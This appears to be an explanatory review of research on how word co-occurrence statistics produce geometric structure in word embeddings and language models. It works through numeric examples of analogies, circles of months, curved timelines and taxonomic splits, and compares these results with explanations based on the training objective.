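Real vocabularies also lack words for most combinations of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues tested whether this matters by simulating 12 attributes, which allow 4,096 possible words. They kept a random 15% of those words and added noise to the statistics. Analogies still worked very well once the embedding had at least 12 dimensions.

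The theory also explains an odd result from 2020. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed the direct evidence for analogies from the text, such as sentences containing both *king* and *queen*, and the analogies still held. Gender affects how a word co-occurs with thousands of others, so the few deleted pairs contribute little to the gender pattern. In the 12-attribute model, the eigenvalues are of order 4,096, and deleting every pair that differs only in gender changes them by an amount of order 64.

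The most doubtful assumption is independence. If royalty changes the typical contexts of words for women differently from those of words for men, the effects of royalty and gender don't multiply, and the parallelogram should be distorted. This may be one reason analogies work for some relations and fail for many others. Words with several meanings, such as "bank", also don't fit, because their counts mix the contexts of all their meanings.

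### Circles from distance in time

Months and years differ by degree, so yes-or-no attributes don't describe them well. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, instead assume that the co-occurrence of two such words depends only on how far apart they are in time, which they call translation symmetry. January and March should then have the same entry in M as June and August.

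Four seasons are enough to show how a circle arises. Suppose the similarity of a season to itself is 1, to either neighbour 0.5, and to the opposite season 0.2. The matrix is

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

and its eigenvectors are

| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue |
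|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

For example, multiplying the top row of the matrix by the second pattern gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The first pattern is the same for every season, so it disappears when we subtract the average. The next two have equal eigenvalues, so they place the seasons at (0.63, 0), (0, 0.63), (−0.63, 0) and (0, −0.63), on a circle in calendar order. Unequal eigenvalues would have given an ellipse. The last pattern raises spring and autumn by 0.22 and lowers summer and winter by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Plots of the months in three dimensions show the same saddle.

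With twelve months, each row of the matrix is again the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. The first pair completes one cycle per year and forms the circle, while the faster waves add ripples. If similarity falls exponentially with distance, the variance of the *n*-th pair is proportional to

1 / (1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ is the distance over which similarity falls by a factor of about 2.7, measured in half-years. With σ = 1, the second pair has 27% of the first pair's variance and the third has 12%. This explains why a plot of the first two components looks like a plain circle even though the full curve ripples.

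### Why a timeline bends

Historical years don't repeat, and the theory predicts that their vectors form an open, rippled curve rather than a straight line. For example, suppose three consecutive decades each have a similarity of 1 to themselves, 0.5 to a neighbour, and 0.25 to a decade two away. The squared distance between two vectors is 2 minus twice their similarity, which gives 1 between neighbours and 1.5 between the first and last decades. On a straight line, the squared distance between the first and last would be 4, so the middle decade must lie off the line between them.

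A linear probe can still read the year from such a curve. The slowest wave rises from one end of the timeline to the other, and adding faster waves in the right proportions straightens it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues prove that the probe's squared error falls roughly as 1/r or faster as the number of components *r* grows. For a map, which has two coordinates, it falls as 1/√r. An accurate probe for dates or latitudes therefore doesn't show that the model represents them along a straight axis.

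They checked this on embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, training the probe on a random half of the years. The error on the training years fell as predicted. With a random split, most test years are close to a training year, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the probe could extend the timeline to dates outside its range.

### Months, years and states in real text

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. How often two months co-occurred depended almost entirely on the time between them and closely followed an exponential curve. The exception was a month's co-occurrence with itself, which barely matters because changing every diagonal entry by the same amount shifts all the eigenvalues equally and doesn't change the eigenvectors. The co-occurrence of years depended less consistently on the time between them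 around the two world wars, which so many articles discuss, and the curve of years has visible kinks there.

The word embeddings were computed directly from the eigenvectors of M, without training a network. The circle of months in these embeddings therefore confirms that Wikipedia has the assumed symmetry, but it doesn't test whether training would find the circle. The comparison with language models is the more independent test, because those models learned from other text with a different objective.

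In Gemma 2 2B, the months formed a circle and the years a rippled curve, much as the theory predicts. Some departures from the theory came from how the model divides text into tokens. Gemma splits each year into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations.

The third test used the 48 contiguous US states. Because states are unevenly spaced, the researchers had to calculate the eigenvectors numerically, using a formula in which co-occurrence falls with distance. They chose the formula's two parameters by eye. The leading patterns varied slowly across the country, and the researchers found similar patterns in word embeddings, in a 308-million-parameter text embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, they left out the first pattern, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others. The agreement for states is only qualitative, which makes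 it weaker evidence than the results for months and years.

The theory's predictions for months and years give roughly the right proportions between components but usually the wrong overall scale. They ignore the fact that about half the eigenvalues of M are negative on Wikipedia, while the Gram matrix of a set of vectors cannot have negative eigenvalues.

Translation symmetry also doesn't fully explain how models represent years. In GPT-2, Modell and colleagues found that a decade late in the twentieth century took up several times as much of the curve as a decade early in the century. If co-occurrence depended only on the number of years between two dates, the spacing should be even, except near the ends of the curve.

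### Erasing the link between months

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues then removed information about how often months appear with each other, which seems most essential to the circle. They describe this as removing all sentences that mention two months, but in the experiment they set every month–month entry of M to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and left the rest of the matrix unchanged. Deleting the sentences would also have removed some co-occurrences between months and other words.

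They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers left "May" out when fitting the circle because it is also a verb. The inner products between months were even close to the co-occurrences that the researchers had erased.

The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. Such words share a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects a large part of the matrix. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words, but the researchers changed only 144 entries. The limit of 1,000 dimensions also matters, because an embedding with unlimited dimensions would reproduce the zeros.

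Even ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the twelve months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers chose the seasonal words by how closely their embeddings related to those of the months, which favoured success. Adding randomly chosen words also improved the reconstruction, but more slowly.

The source of a shape may therefore be hard to find by filtering out the training sentences that state a relation directly. The geometry may barely change, because thousands of other sentences carry the same information.

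### Broad and fine distinctions in a taxonomy

Concepts can also differ by their place in a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, assumes that two words co-occur less often the further apart they are in WordNet's tree of categories.

Consider an example with two birds, *owl* and *robin*, and two fish, *trout* and *salmon*. Suppose the similarity is 1 between a word and itself, 0.5 between the two birds or the two fish, and 0.2 between a bird and a fish.

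| Pattern (owl, robin, trout, salmon) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.1 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 |

The pattern that separates birds from fish comes before those that separate the individual species. It accounts for 1.1/2.1, or 52%, of the variance left after subtracting the average. The numbers are nearly the same as for the seasons, but each season has two close neighbours and each species has only one, so the species split into two groups instead of forming a circle.

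Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds in larger symmetric trees, including those where the categories themselves are words, as long as similarity is positive and falls with distance. The leading pattern depends only on a word's level in the tree. Among the main patterns that separate branches, each split has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of any split below it. They call the result hierarchical splitting geometry. Irregular trees, which are usual in WordNet, should follow it only approximately.

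To test the theory, they selected 11,735 words with a reasonably clear single meaning and measured their co-occurrence on Wikipedia. The average entry of M fell with distance *d* in the tree roughly as

1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

which is about 0.57 for a word and its immediate category and 0.17 for two members of the same category. In terms of counts, those values correspond to appearing together about 1.8 and 1.2 times as often as chance predicts.

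They then took up to 5,000 symmetric 15-word subtrees from each of 21 broad categories, such as "organism" and "cognition". For each subtree, they measured how much the leading eigenvectors of the actual Gram matrix overlapped with those the formula predicted. A score of 1 means the leading subspaces coincide, and a random subspace of *k* dimensions would score *k*/15 on average.

Both the word embeddings and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B scored well above shuffled controls. One control kept the same 15 vectors and only reassigned them to different places in the tree, so the high scores depend on each word's place in the tree. Using smaller subtrees of seven words allowed tests in 144 categories, most of which also scored above this control.

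The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B than in the unembedding, though the scores were still above the controls. The prompts contained only the word itself, and the researchers didn't search for the best layer, so the theory might do better with other prompts or layers. But it makes sense that fixed word statistics would best describe the unembedding, where each token also has one fixed vector.

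Nava and Wyart use the theory to challenge Park and colleagues' explanation of hierarchy, in which the step from "animal" to "bird" is perpendicular to "animal" because this lets a model change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. They generated embeddings from the fitted formula alone and found that the step was again nearly perpendicular. This shows that the pattern needs no special mechanism for hierarchies. But it is only weak evidence that the pattern comes from co-occurrence, since categories made of unrelated words can pass similar tests. The order of the splits is better evidence because it disappears when the words are shuffled.

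### Larger patterns are learned sooner

The eigenvalues may also predict when each distinction appears during training. Suppose that training starts from very small weights and minimises the squared difference between the embeddings' Gram matrix and M. The strength *a* of a pattern then grows, up to a choice of time units, as

da/dt = 2a(λ − a)

At first, a pattern that is almost absent grows slowly because *a* is small. It then rises quickly and levels off at λ. Starting from a strength of 0.001, the patterns in the two examples reach half their final strength at these times:

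| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four species | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Birds against fish | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| One species against the other in its family | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Circle of seasons | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Alternating seasons | 0.2 | 13.2 |

The model separates birds from fish well before it separates owls from robins, and its representations of the seasons form a circle long before the circle bends.

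Andrew Saxe and colleagues derived exact solutions of this kind for multilayer linear networks in 2014 and 2019, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) recounts. They also obtained a circle from artificial data with a repeating structure. Karkada, Simon and colleagues found that their approximation of word2vec likewise learns one perpendicular subspace at a time.

The order depends on how the model is trained. If the patterns start at a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.001, the family and species splits form almost together, at times 1.0 and 1.4. The loss function also matters. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states that Saxe and colleagues' solution assumes a squared-error loss, perpendicular inputs and small starting weights. In its own simplified model of next-token prediction, weighting the squared error differently made all the patterns form at the same time. Language models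 are normally trained with cross-entropy, which penalises the model according to the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct token, so the same order isn't guaranteed in them.

The tests of the three shapes in Gemma used fully trained models, so they can't show the order in which a model learns distinctions between words. Studies of Pythia partly support the idea that simple statistics shape a model first. During training, its predictions match the frequencies of single words, then pairs, then longer phrases. But this doesn't show that the model learns broad distinctions between words before fine ones.

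The crosscoder studies seem to point the opposite way, since latents for particular tokens emerged before latents for grammatical categories. The two findings need not conflict, because a latent can detect a token before the model has learned how that token relates to similar words, and the eigenvalue theory is about those relations.

A direct test would use M to calculate the eigenvalues of many broad and fine splits, then measure at each checkpoint how much of each split the model's Gram matrix contains. The theory predicts that the time a split takes to reach half strength is roughly proportional to 1/λ. If fine splits with large eigenvalues appeared before broad ones with small eigenvalues, that would be especially good evidence, because a general tendency to learn simple things first wouldn't predict that order.

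### The training objective as an explanation

A rival explanation puts more weight on how models are trained. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) assume that hidden concepts determine both the context and the next token. They argue that the next-token objective and the implicit bias of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together promote linear representations. Implicit bias is the tendency to reach some solutions and not others when many fit the data equally well.

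A simplified case shows how such a bias could produce a shared direction. Suppose that after "she", the log odds of *queen* against *king* and of *woman* against *man* should both be 2, and after "he" both should be −2. The model could use one gender direction for both pairs of words, or two perpendicular directions, one per pair, with each context vector pointing partly along both. Both solutions give identical predictions, but the smallest possible sum of the squared lengths of the two context vectors and the two word differences is 8 with a shared direction and about 11.3 with separate ones. A training procedure that favours small weights will therefore tend to produce the shared direction.

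Jiang and colleagues found that linear representations emerged in models trained on data from their hidden-concept process. They also confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2. The experiments on artificial data show that the hidden-concept structure is enough to produce linear representations, but not whether it is the main cause in ordinary text.

Word embeddings computed directly from co-occurrence statistics, with no gradient descent, already contain parallelograms, circles and splits between categories, which limits how much of this geometry can be attributed to the training procedure. Explaining why concepts become directions also isn't enough to explain why months form a circle or why birds separate from fish before owls separate from robins.

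Word statistics don't fully determine the geometry. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for when it is the current word and one for when it is context, and the data constrain only the inner products between the two sets. If we stretch all the current-word vectors along one axis and shrink the context vectors along it by the same factor, every inner product stays the same. Parallelograms remain parallelograms, but the circle of months becomes an ellipse. Whether the months form a circle therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming starting weights that keep the two sets balanced throughout training.

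The two explanations are therefore partly complementary. Researchers could separate their contributions by training models on the same text with different objectives or starting weights, and then training models the same way on texts with different co-occurrence statistics.

### Where word counts are not enough

Co-occurrence counts ignore word order. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contribute the same counts, so no theory based on these counts can explain how a model represents who is chasing whom.

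Context can also change the shape. When Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the single word "May", the word's activation was away from the circle of months in every layer. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", this distortion faded over successive layers. Fixed word statistics can explain why "May" starts out of place, but the network has to use the rest of the prompt to correct it.

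Some features represent information that the model has to compute from its input. The number of characters since the last line break depends on the layout of the text so far, and which player's disc is on an Othello square depends on all the moves. The representations of character counts lie on a rippled curve, and the mathematics may be similar to that of curves predicted from word co-occurrence, because nearby counts have similar representations. But co-occurrence can't explain that similarity, because the count isn't a word in the text.

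The theory might extend to statistics within a prompt. For words arranged on a grid, it predicts that an embedding reproduces the centre of the grid accurately but distorts the edges. Core Francisco Park and colleagues had seen the same distortion when Llama processed a long list of words produced by random steps on a grid. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues hypothesize that the model may calculate something like co-occurrence statistics while processing the prompt, but a model that only mixed each word's vector with its neighbours' could produce a similar geometry.

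Explaining how a shape arises also doesn't show whether a model uses it. Word statistics may account for the calendar circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral, but they don't explain why only Mistral can do calendar arithmetic. Explaining that difference requires studying the computation in Mistral's later layers.
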